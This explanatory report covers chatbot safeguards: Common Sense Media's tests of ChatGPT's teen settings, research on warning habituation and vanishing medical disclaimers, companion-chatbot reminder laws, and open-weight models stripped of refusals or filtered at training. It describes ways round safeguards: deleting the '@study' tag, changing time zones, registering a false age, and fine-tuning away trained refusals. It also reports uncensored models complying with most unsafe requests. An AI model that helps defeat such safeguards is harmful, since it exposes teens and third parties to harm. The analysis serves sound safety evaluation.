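OpenAI told the group that alerts can't be sent until accounts have been linked for about three hours, and that much of the testing took place before then. The group found that some of its new accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, but it doesn't say how many of each. It stands by its conclusion. The accounts that did produce alerts had been linked for weeks, so their results fit both OpenAI's explanation and the group's. A better test would link several new accounts, leave them for a day and then send one explicit message from each.

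Even if OpenAI is right, the delay matters because a parent is especially likely to link accounts on an evening when something has frightened them, and alerts may not work until that night is over. OpenAI tells parents about the delay in its help pages, but it updated one of them to state the three-hour requirement only after the group's tests. The alerts also omitted the time of the conversation, so a parent couldn't tell whether the danger was an hour or a day old.

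#### Crisis referrals

ChatGPT can also direct a teen to help without involving a parent. Of the 390 mental health prompts in the group's set, the psychiatrists judged that 201 warranted a crisis resource. Testers sent these from linked accounts with a stated age of 13 before and after the launch:

| What ChatGPT's reply included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
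| A specific kind of medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any resource, including general medical help | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

After the launch, ChatGPT gave no resource in about one case in four. The share of replies that gave one fell from 77% to 74%, a difference of about six prompts that could easily be due to chance. Hotline referrals fell more, by about 20 prompts, mainly in conversations about depression, mood, mania and psychosis. For suicide and self-harm, ChatGPT named a hotline in 77% of replies, down from 88%, and gave some resource in 88% both before and after.

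Hotline counts alone make the change look worse than it was. ChatGPT encouraged teens to tell a trusted adult more often than before, which for many 13-year-olds with low mood is better advice than a hotline number. The group's clinical reviewers also judged much of what the new replies said to be sound. OpenAI told Axios that its own, larger data show an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18 over the period (Fried, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says*). Both this and the test results could be true. For example, if more teens talked to ChatGPT about a crisis in September than in July, the number of hotlines displayed could rise while the share of replies that included one fell.

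The protections against harmful content did better. Unlike a hotline, which helps only a teen who calls it, a refusal can protect a teen who doesn't want protection. ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual roleplay in the group's standard set. It generally didn't provide methods of self-harm or plans for extreme dieting, but there were lapses, including a violent scene that it continued after saying it wouldn't.

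#### Leaving Study mode

Study mode gives hints and questions instead of answers. A parent can schedule study hours, during which each new chat starts in this mode. ChatGPT applied the mode by putting the tag "@study" in front of the teen's message. When testers deleted the tag, which they had to do only once per chat, ChatGPT completed every assignment they gave it.

When testers in Study mode asked ChatGPT to do their homework, it frequently showed a menu with the option "Show me the answer", so teens often didn't need to delete anything. During study hours, the menu appeared in 43% of replies to a 13-year-old whose account was linked to a parent's. It appeared in 90% of replies to a 17-year-old who had no linked parent account and had turned on Study mode.

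With Study mode off, ChatGPT showed a homework reminder in 91% of 80 runs and completed the assignment in all 80. Before the launch, it had completed about 80% of assignments. ChatGPT therefore protected slightly less against copying after the reminder was added, though a change in the model could also explain the difference.

OpenAI confirmed to Fried that it deliberately lets teens leave Study mode during study hours. It had consulted education experts and teens, and wanted something more flexible than a lock. This is a reasonable choice for homework, since a student may need a quick fact and can copy answers from many other places. OpenAI's help page accurately tells parents that study hours determine how chats start. But some parents will mistake the schedule for a restriction because only they can change it, and although they get a message when the teen unlinks the accounts, they get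 none when the teen leaves Study mode.

Quiet hours, which are meant as a restriction, worked better. ChatGPT shut down for the scheduled period, and testers found no way around this within the app, but they could get in by changing the device's time zone. OpenAI could close that gap by using the parent's time zone instead of the teen's clock.

### Teens who register as adults

All these protections depend on OpenAI treating the account as a teen's. The simplest way for a teen to avoid them is to enter an earlier birth year at sign-up. This takes less effort than deleting "@study" in every chat, and it also removes the limits on sensitive content that a teen can't otherwise turn off.

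OpenAI's backstop is age prediction, which it began rolling out in January 2026. *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that a model examines signals such as the general topics a user discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and the age of their account. If the model estimates that the user may be under 18, ChatGPT applies the teen protections, even if the user gave an adult date of birth. Adults misjudged as minors can remove the protections by verifying their age through Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie or a government ID.

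Common Sense Media's testers tried to trigger this system from several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 new chats. They wrote about puberty, summer camps, middle-school homework and needing their parents to drive them, and some said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT sometimes correctly stated that the user was 13, but none of the accounts moved to the teen settings.

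According to Fried, OpenAI says that age prediction can take up to two weeks and deliberately relies on several signals rather than a stated age alone. In the meantime, OpenAI gives users some added content protections, though weaker than those in ChatGPT for Teens. The test ended too early to show whether the system would have eventually moved the accounts. But it does show that a 13-year-old who enters a false age can use ChatGPT for at least a week without the full teen protections, even after stating their real age.

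OpenAI has good reasons not to act on a single message. An adult may type "I'm 13" as a joke, while writing a story or when asking a question on behalf of a child. But leaving a teen in the adult settings is the worse mistake, because the teen may go without protection in a crisis, while an adult wrongly placed in the teen settings loses some features until they verify their age. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says the company defaults to a safer experience when it isn't confident of someone's age. A week of conversations about middle school should be enough to make the user's age uncertain.

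The amount of protection lost depends on how often age prediction misses these teens and whether they have more risky conversations than other teens. OpenAI would need to publish data on both to make it possible to calculate.

The selfie or ID check is stricter than age prediction, but a mistake there could last longer. OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account once the user has verified as an adult, so age prediction could not later catch a teen who passed the check with an older friend's help. Requiring the check of everyone would catch more teens at sign-up, but every adult would then have to show their face or an identity document to use a chatbot.

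### Restrictions that nobody can switch off

A company can prevent teens from turning off a safeguard, but they may then look for other ways around it. The number who do so is hard to measure, because a teen who succeeds usually appears in the company's figures as an adult or not at all.

Australia has banned social media accounts for children under 16, and TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* reports that Meta blocked more than 750,000 under-16 accounts there. That is a large measured effect on accounts compared with the adoption of Take a Break. But it doesn't show how many children stopped using Meta's apps, because one child can have several accounts, and a child who loses one can open another with a false age.

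The United Kingdom's age checks produced even more misleading evidence. In July 2025, the country began requiring websites and apps to check users' ages before showing pornography and some other harmful material. Within days, VPN apps rose to the top of the UK download charts. A VPN (virtual private network) can make a user appear to be in another country, where the checks don't apply.

Much of the spike in VPN downloads may have come from adults, though many people took it as evidence that children were getting around the law. Adults who didn't want to show an ID to a pornography site also had a reason to download a VPN, and they far outnumber children. A download also doesn't show that anyone kept using the app. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, later reported that daily use of VPN apps had roughly doubled after the checks began and then partly fallen back by November. That is better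 evidence than the download charts because it measures use over several months, but it still combines adults and children. To estimate evasion by children, researchers would need to ask or observe the same children before and after the change, including those who already used a VPN for games or privacy.

A VPN can help users avoid a rule that applies in one country if the website judges location by the internet connection. ChatGPT's teen settings follow the account, so they still apply when a teen connects through another country. A second account with a false age is a more effective way to avoid them.

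Teens can also use a different chatbot. In a 2026 survey by the Youth AI Safety Institute, 67% of children aged 9 to 17 had used an AI chatbot and 40% named ChatGPT. If everyone who named ChatGPT had used it, about two in five of the young chatbot users didn't name it. Many children therefore already know an alternative, and a teen whose request ChatGPT refuses may need only a few seconds to open one with weaker protections. The figures don't show that anyone left ChatGPT because of its teen settings, since children may have started with another product.

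## Warnings, disclaimers and reminders in chatbots

Chatbot warnings avoid the main weakness of parental controls, which is that someone has to find them and switch them on. A company can show a warning to every user from the first day, so protection depends almost entirely on whether people act on it.

A standing notice, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", stays on the screen whatever the user asks. A disclaimer inside an answer comes only with some replies, for example when a model adds that it isn't a doctor. A timed reminder interrupts a long conversation with a suggestion to take a break or a statement that the chatbot isn't human. Each works only if the user gets through several steps:

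| Message | What the user must notice | What the user must believe | What the user must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing notice | A line of small print, on an occasion when the answer is wrong | This particular answer could be wrong | Check it elsewhere and find the error |
| Disclaimer inside an answer | One sentence among several paragraphs of advice | Fluent advice may still be bad advice | Ask a professional before acting on it |
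| Timed reminder | The interruption | The conversation has gone on too long, or the attachment is unwise | Stop for a while, or depend less on the chatbot |

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of how people use AI systems that may give them wrong information. Nearly all measured whether people relied on the answers, but few measured whether people had doubted or checked them first. So when a warning fails in such a study, it is often unclear whether people overlooked it, didn't believe it, or checked the answer and missed the error.

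### How people respond to repeated warnings

The best evidence on repeated warnings comes from computer security. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) followed the same people over days and weeks, which earlier studies of habituation to security warnings had not done.

In the first experiment, 15 people each lay in a brain scanner at the same time of day for five days while a camera tracked their eyes. They saw 260 images a day, for three seconds each, and rated how severe the warnings among them were. Twenty of the warnings always looked the same, while another 20 changed between showings, with a symbol, a red background or a short animation.

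Activity in visual areas of the brain fell as the warnings repeated, and the average number of points people's eyes rested on fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. The researchers used new images each day to help separate habituation from tiredness. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline. People habituated more slowly to warnings that changed.

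The second experiment measured behavior. The researchers built an app store for Android phones and asked students to install and rank three apps from it every weekday for three weeks. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to refuse any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data. The students had to pass a quiz on these four permissions, and they knew they could lose their course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

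The 102 students in the analysis saw about five permission warnings a day, roughly a third of them for risky apps. At the start, they refused 87% of the risky apps. By the end, that rate had fallen to 55% among students whose warnings always looked the same and 76% among those whose warnings kept changing.

The students knew which apps to refuse, so ignorance can't explain the decline. Habituation may not explain all of it either. Refusing an app meant finding another one to finish the day's task, and the apps were in fact safe, so some students may have concluded that the rule didn't matter. But students in both groups had these reasons, and the researchers had assigned the two designs at random, so the 21-point gap is good evidence that a changing appearance helps.

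Students were also more likely to refuse a risky app after a break of a day or more. In the team's statistical model, the break offset the effect of about 29 earlier warnings, or six days' worth, though the estimate is very imprecise. Even the changing warnings lost some of their effect within three weeks, and a chatbot user may see the same notice for years.

Other messages on the screen can make users pay even less attention to warnings. *The Fog of Warnings* describes three experiments, two in the field and one with brain imaging, in which habituation to ordinary notifications carried over to security warnings. The effect was weaker for warnings that looked or worked differently from notifications. A chatbot's standing notice is usually small print that needs no response, so it has neither advantage.

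### Warnings that people heed

People don't inevitably ignore warnings. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, counted responses to more than 25 million security warnings in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Each warning filled the page, and the user had to leave the site or click through to it. The click-through rates varied widely:

| Subject of the warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
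| Malware (harmful software) | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing (a fake site that steals passwords) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| A fault in the certificate that proves a site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Design probably explains only part of the gap between the browsers' certificate warnings. Chrome gave users no way past the warning on some important sites, such as PayPal, and the study left those cases out. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points. Firefox also remembered which sites a user had chosen to trust, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. Someone who turned back from one site with a faulty certificate and visited another nine times would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome's repeated warnings may also have led people to pay less attention to them.

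A later change within Chrome gives clearer evidence that design matters. After Google redesigned the certificate warning, the share of users who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%.

The malware warnings were nearly all correct, they stopped users at the moment of danger, and users could stay safe by leaving. A chatbot's standing notice lacks these advantages, since it appears with right and wrong answers alike, doesn't interrupt the user, and the safe choice takes extra work.

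Hospital software that alerts doctors to dangerous drug combinations is a closer comparison, because many of its alerts are false alarms. Between 2019 and 2021, prescribers at one large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases, so most overrides were probably acceptable. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) were clinically relevant, though the researchers had deliberately chosen types of alert that doctors often overrode.

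A doctor who overrides an alert may still act on its advice. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of alerts. In about 60% of those cases, they explained that they would monitor the patient or adjust the dose as recommended.

### Standing notices and reliance on AI answers

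Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings about AI errors have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. In one of the experiments, by Kıyak and colleagues, medical students used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses, and a standard warning that it can make mistakes did not change how they took its advice. In another, by Spearing and colleagues, drawing attention to the source of information made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims.

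Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, got a better result by ending each chatbot answer with a reminder to verify it. They asked 400 people to attempt two hard logic questions from a law-school entrance test and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again. One group saw the reminder with all the advice.

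Half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong. Among people whose first answer differed from the advice, those who saw the reminder followed wrong advice 44% of the time, compared with 56% for those who saw plain advice. The reminder group followed correct advice slightly more often (71% against 66%), but that difference could easily be due to chance. The reminder therefore prevented about a fifth of the cases in which people would have followed wrong advice.

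This evidence is fairly weak. The difference for wrong advice was borderline significant, and the team tested three interventions on several measures. In the jar task, the reminder didn't improve people's ability to tell good advice from bad. Participants also couldn't follow the reminder, because the researchers had told them not to consult other sources, so it could only make them more doubtful or encourage them to think harder.

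Each person saw the reminder only four times, and Bo and colleagues warn that users may learn to ignore it. If the reminder's effect faded as quickly as adherence to Vance and colleagues' unchanging warnings, the reduction of about 21% would shrink to about 14% in three weeks. The effect could fade faster in a chatbot that shows the same sentence dozens of times a day.

A warning is also of limited use to people who can't tell when the AI is wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed five difficult questions with an AI assistant that consistently argued for either the correct answer or the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the consistently right assistants 67% of the time and the consistently wrong ones 21%. Without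 this feedback, the wrong assistants persuaded participants 48% of the time and the right ones 38%.

The experiments didn't test warnings, and real chatbots are right far more often than the unhelpful assistants were. But many chatbot users, like the people in the experiments who got no feedback, don't learn whether an answer was right. Someone who acts on a wrong answer about tax or nutrition may not find out for years, if ever.

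Checking every answer is rarely practical. Suppose a chatbot gets one answer in 50 wrong and each check takes two minutes. A user who checked everything would spend, on average, 100 minutes to find one error. Skipping most checks may be sensible, but a disclaimer that is always on display doesn't help the user decide which answers to check.

More specific information seems to work better. In another study from the review, Cabrera and colleagues told users where an AI system tended to fail, which helped them catch errors in three kinds of task. Links to sources can also reduce reliance on wrong answers because they make checking easier. Explanations alone can increase that reliance by making a wrong answer more convincing.

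Users who don't check a chatbot's answers depend on the company to prevent errors. The company can, for example, have the model draw on a verified collection of documents or have staff review some answers before users see them. Blanchard and colleagues doubt that disclaimers give companies much legal protection. They cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's misleading answer even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

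### The disappearance of medical disclaimers

Even an attentive user can't respond to a message the company has stopped showing. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put each of 500 medical questions three times to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted a disclaimer only if the answer said explicitly that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice.

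The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 to 0.97% for 2025. The first figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the second is an average of four models from different companies, so the comparison isn't like for like. But the rate also fell within each of those companies:

| Company | Earlier model | Answers with a disclaimer | 2025 model | Answers with a disclaimer |
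|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo (2022) | 26.3% | GPT-4.5 | 0% |
| xAI | Grok Beta (2023) | 6% | Grok 3 | 0% |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash (2024) | 57.2% | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus (2024) | 7.3% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.8% |

The paper's result for medical images is less reliable. The paper gives an average of 1.05% for 2025 but also reports rates of 26% to 69% for Gemini 2.0 Flash on the three types of image. Including those rates would raise the average of the four models tested to about 10%, still below the 19.6% reported for 2023.

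Sharma and colleagues sent their questions through the interface that software developers use, not through the companies' apps, so app users may still see a standing notice next to an answer that has no disclaimer. The team also didn't count advice to consult a doctor as a disclaimer. That was a consistent way to measure what models disclose about themselves, but it left out the sentence most likely to help a patient, who can act on "see a doctor today" but not on "I am an AI."

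The older disclaimers weren't always where they were most needed, either. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health, but in only 13.7% of those about emergencies and 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions.

Sharma and colleagues found that models which interpreted images more accurately tended to include fewer disclaimers. Companies may have judged that better models needed fewer warnings, but accuracy also rose over the same years for other reasons, and the study can't establish why the disclaimers disappeared. It didn't measure patients' behaviour, so any harm from losing the disclaimers is also unknown. The experiments on general warnings give some reason to think the harm was small, at least for disclaimers that didn't recommend an action.

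### Reminders required by law

While companies were dropping medical disclaimers, two US states began to require reminders in companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. New York's rule, published in New York State Senate's *§ 1702. Notifications* (2025), requires the operator to tell users clearly at the beginning of an interaction that they are not communicating with a human. The operator need not give this opening notice more than once a day, but must repeat it at least every three hours during a continuing interaction. The rule applies to users of all ages and took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). The state's attorney general enforces it.

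California's SB 243 requires the three-hourly reminder only for users the operator knows are minors. According to LegiScan's *CA SB243*, the message must remind them to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. For everyone else, the operator must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise mistake it for a human, according to a California Senate summary. An earlier version of the bill, summarised by the California Assembly, would have required the three-hourly reminder for all users.

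Many heavy users will never see a reminder that appears every three hours. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot for two hours every evening would get New York's opening notification each day but never the later reminder. A teenager in California with the same habit would never get the suggestion to take a break. A teenager whom the operator believed to be an adult would not get it either. California requires the reminder to be on "by default", which seems to allow operators to let minors turn it off.

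Daily users in New York could see the opening notification 365 times a year, which makes habituation likely if it always looks the same. The rule doesn't prescribe exact wording, so operators could vary the message. A separate bill in the New York State Senate would make varying the message harder by requiring a fixed statement that the companion is "a computer program and not a human being".

SB 243 also requires companies to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, these reports cover the company's crisis protocols and the number of times it referred users to crisis services. These figures don't measure whether anyone took a break after a reminder.

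### Whether the reminders help

The New York lawmaker Alex Bores defended reminders that a chatbot is an AI by arguing that people can know this and still begin to treat it as human. In BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025), he argues that an interruption can disrupt the process of becoming attached. The reminders are therefore meant to change how people feel, so evidence that users know the chatbot is an AI wouldn't show that the reminders work.

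Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology at Michigan State University, argued in an opinion piece in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in early 2026 that reminding users a chatbot isn't human may not work and could harm some of them. Laestadius told The Independent that the evidence "does not currently support" the idea that remembering a chatbot isn't human prevents attachment.

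Some people may confide in a chatbot because it isn't human. Campos-Castillo gives the example of users who think that a chatbot, unlike a person, won't judge them, tease them or turn a whole school against them. Reminding these users that the chatbot isn't human could encourage them to reveal more. WUWM (2026) reports the researchers' concern that what users reveal lacks the legal protection of a conversation with a doctor or lawyer.

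The researchers also worry that the reminder could make an isolated person feel worse. Campos-Castillo warns in the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* that the reminder could lead someone to think about leaving this reality to join the chatbot. A young person who died by suicide had expressed this wish in a final message.

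That case shows that the wish can exist, but not that a reminder caused or strengthened it. The argument about confiding is a more persuasive reason to doubt the reminders' benefits, because it identifies a group for whom talking to an AI is part of the appeal. It doesn't establish how large that group is or how much more its members would disclose after being reminded of something they already know.

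Habituation could reduce a reminder's harm as well as its benefit, since people are unlikely to be upset by a message they no longer notice. But some users may habituate less than others. A contented user might dismiss the reminder without reading it, while a lonely one might find it painful every time. The average effect across all users could then be close to zero even if the reminder was hurting a few of them badly.

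These objections apply mainly to the statement that the chatbot isn't human. A suggestion to take a break, which California also requires for minors, doesn't tell lonely users that their companion is unreal. But like Instagram's Take a Break, it works only if the user stops. Both states also require companies to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. This protection doesn't depend on users heeding a reminder, but they still have to contact the service.

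Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want researchers to find out how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best, according to Michigan State University (2026). A company could test this by randomly assigning adults in states without a reminder law to receive a break reminder, a "not human" reminder or neither. It would need to follow them for months, including those who left the app, and report results separately for people who were lonely at the start. Comparing New York users before and after November 2025 with users in other states would be cheaper, but it would work only if companies hadn't introduced the same reminders everywhere at once.

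## Safety filters on models that anyone can download

A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can put a filter between the model and every user. It gives up that control when it publishes an open-weight model, because people can download the model and run it on their own computers, where the company can't see or block their requests.

People also have different reasons for not cooperating. A driver who stops watching the road doesn't want to crash, but someone who removes the filter from a downloaded model may want what the filter blocks, and the harm often falls on somebody else.

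### Where a safeguard can sit

| Safeguard | Who controls it after download | What it takes to get past it |
|---|---|---|
| A separate filter that checks requests or answers | Whoever runs the model | Running the model without the filter |
| Refusals trained into the model | Whoever runs the model, since they can alter the weights | Technical skill, or a copy that someone else has altered |
| Dangerous knowledge left out of the training data | The developer made the choice before release, but users can add knowledge | Finding the missing knowledge and supplying it |

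Trained refusals are harder to remove than a separate filter, but they leave the dangerous knowledge in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, says that safety training is often a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has. Further training can remove the wrapper.

Only one person has to remove a downloadable model's refusals, because that person can publish the result, and people with no technical skill can then download it. By contrast, a teenager who wants to avoid ChatGPT's teen settings has to get around them personally.

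### Stable Diffusion's optional filter

In 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from written descriptions. The software came with an optional filter that checked finished images for sexual content. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) point out that such filters are often ineffective on open models.

The filter was still useful to people who didn't want to see sexual images by accident, and to businesses that wanted to keep such images out of their products. But these users were unlikely to misuse the model anyway. If 99% of users had kept the filter on, and the other 1% were the people who wanted to make abusive images, the filter would have prevented almost no deliberate misuse. The actual share of users who kept it on is unknown, because nobody has recorded how people run the model at home.

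### Deepfake models

Hawkins and his colleagues at Oxford counted altered image models that produce pictures of particular people. They found 34,439 tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. People had downloaded these models 14.9 million times since November 2022. The team also examined popular versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer open model, on Civitai and Hugging Face, the largest general site for sharing AI models. More than 2,000 of these versions depicted identifiable people, 96% of them women.

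Not everyone depicted by the "Celebrity" models was famous. More than 1,000 of these models had tags that mentioned Instagram, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there. The original image model probably couldn't draw that person until someone trained it further on a small set of photographs, so leaving the person out of the original training data would not have prevented the deepfakes.

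The download count is good evidence that these models are popular and easy to get, but it can't show how many deepfakes they produced or how many people they harmed. One user may download hundreds of models and never open them, while another makes thousands of images with a single model. The count also leaves out models that people shared privately. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues didn't generate any images, so they couldn't measure what the models produced. Some of the pictures may have been harmless. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy" and 0.2% had "nude", although Civitai banned sexual images of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid those tags.

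### Language models with their refusals removed

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 "uncensored" language models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face. The uncensored models averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. A typical one had far fewer, because a few very popular models raised the average. The tenth most downloaded had 2.6 million, so the top ten accounted for at least 14% of the total.

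A later survey, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), covers January 2024 to early March 2026. It counts 3,471 original altered models and 8,164 copies that other people had repackaged, mostly by compressing them to run on ordinary computers. People published about 89 new originals a month until November 2025, when a new tool made it much easier to remove refusals. The rate then rose to about 338 a month.

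10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended these models. It used an AI model to sort them, which labelled 25% as explicitly malicious, such as programs for fraud or for writing malware, and the other 75% as usable for lawful or harmful purposes. Nobody checked the labels against human judgement, so these percentages are rough.

An altered model isn't necessarily dangerous. Uncensored models don't comply with every unsafe request, and 10a Labs cites a 2025 study in which they complied with 74.1%. When a model does comply, its instructions may be useless. Some users, such as crime novelists and people who test their own company's security, also have good reasons to want fewer refusals. To estimate the harm, researchers would need to trace crimes to these models and work out which crimes the criminals couldn't have committed without them.

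### What hosting sites can do

Once people have downloaded a model, the developer can't recall it, but the sites that host altered versions can take them down. The sites' rules seem to make some difference. In the Oxford study, deepfake versions made up about 4% of the Stable Diffusion and Flux models examined on Hugging Face and 18% of those on Civitai. Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people it depicted. Civitai's rules in early 2025 mostly covered the sample images on a model's page, so a model that could produce sexual images of a real woman could stay up if its sample images weren't sexual. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers selected models differently on the two sites and the sites attract different users.

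Civitai enforced its rules on images of children more actively. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models for making child sexual abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models for producing photorealistic images of minors.

Removing an original model does little once it has spread, according to 10a Labs, because copies remain under other accounts and on other sites. 10a Labs suggests that acting against the people who repackage models would have more effect, since three accounts made 52% of the copies. One of those accounts, which had 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs has no figures on whether fewer people used those models afterwards.

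Inconvenience alone might reduce use. New applications built on uncensored models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. This growth began before the surge in altered models, and 10a Labs links it to a service that made the models easier to install. If easy installation attracts users, removing models from the most convenient sites should deter some of them, though determined criminals would probably still find a copy.

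### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that had never learned the dangerous material could withstand an uncooperative user. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model learned from all the data, but for the others the team first filtered out documents that might teach them about biological weapons.

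The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of specialist vocabulary. This was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in the final stage. In a milder version, a small AI classifier checked the documents rejected in the final stage and restored those it classified as harmless. Even when the team used the classifier in both stages, filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

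The team tested the models on questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but not dangerous in itself. In the first test, the model chose from four possible answers. In the second, it assessed each answer separately, so it couldn't pick the right one by comparing them. Guessing would score about 25% on either test.

| Training data | Four answers together | Each answer separately | Average on general tests |
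|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strict filter throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Strict filter, then classifier in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

When the filtered models couldn't compare the answers, they did about as well as guessing. Their general ability hardly changed.

The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific papers. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 training steps, whereas safeguards added after the original training usually fail within a few hundred steps of this kind of attack.

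The filtered models also withstood accidental damage. Companies often train an open model further on their own documents, which can unintentionally weaken its safeguards. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on Wikipedia articles, "circuit breaking", a method that disrupts a finished model's processing of harmful material, quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on the weapons-related questions did not rise.

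Ten thousand steps is not a high barrier, though, because the attack took about 17 hours on two specialised chips. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run it could continue for longer at little extra cost. They think good training material would be harder to obtain, because the dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make. That is plausible, but they also say nobody knows how much effort it would take to make a dataset for a real attack. The models were small and weaker than others of their size, and answering multiple-choice questions is very different from making a weapon.

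Later work has improved on the method. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual tokens instead of whole documents preserves more harmless knowledge, and that filtering works better in larger models. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered it out and also repeatedly trained the model to get worse at predicting medical text. To bring a 1-billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone.

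Filtering the training data seems to keep facts out of a model but not to prevent bad behaviour. In other studies, removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate into producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, while a model can be rude or obey a harmful request without any special knowledge.

### Supplying the missing knowledge

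A user can also give a filtered model the missing facts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each based on the summary of a biology paper, and the filtered models did well when given the summary with the question. Adding circuit breaking made them worse at using the summaries, but none of the safeguards held up when a user both trained the model further and supplied the text.

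O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model gives limited extra help in such cases, because someone who can find the right paper can read it without the model. This is convincing when the user needs a single fact, but less so when a highly capable model could explain a paper the user doesn't understand, combine it with five others and work out why an experiment failed. Those abilities come from general scientific training. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism published at West Point, points out that a model that can reason like a chemist with a doctorate will also understand explosives.

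### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model about 400 times the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot had removed material related to cyberattacks from its training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of the company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

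| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

Removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it cancelled only about a sixth of the model's improvement over its predecessor, K3, and the released model still succeeded more than twice as often as K3.

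The timing of the filtering probably explains part of this. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with further training, so it started with whatever K3 had already learned about hacking. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot removed security material later in training, from a collection of general data and from the tasks on which the model learned by trial and error. O'Brien and colleagues had filtered their training data from the beginning.

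Hacking also depends less on specialist facts than the biology questions did. Finding a flaw to attack a program is much like finding it to fix it, and Moonshot kept the general coding tasks that teach both. The test also supplied a lot of information. Maier reports that the model received the program's source code and a short hint, so the test was more like the biology questions that came with a summary than those that didn't. Moonshot's figures can't show how much each factor contributed.

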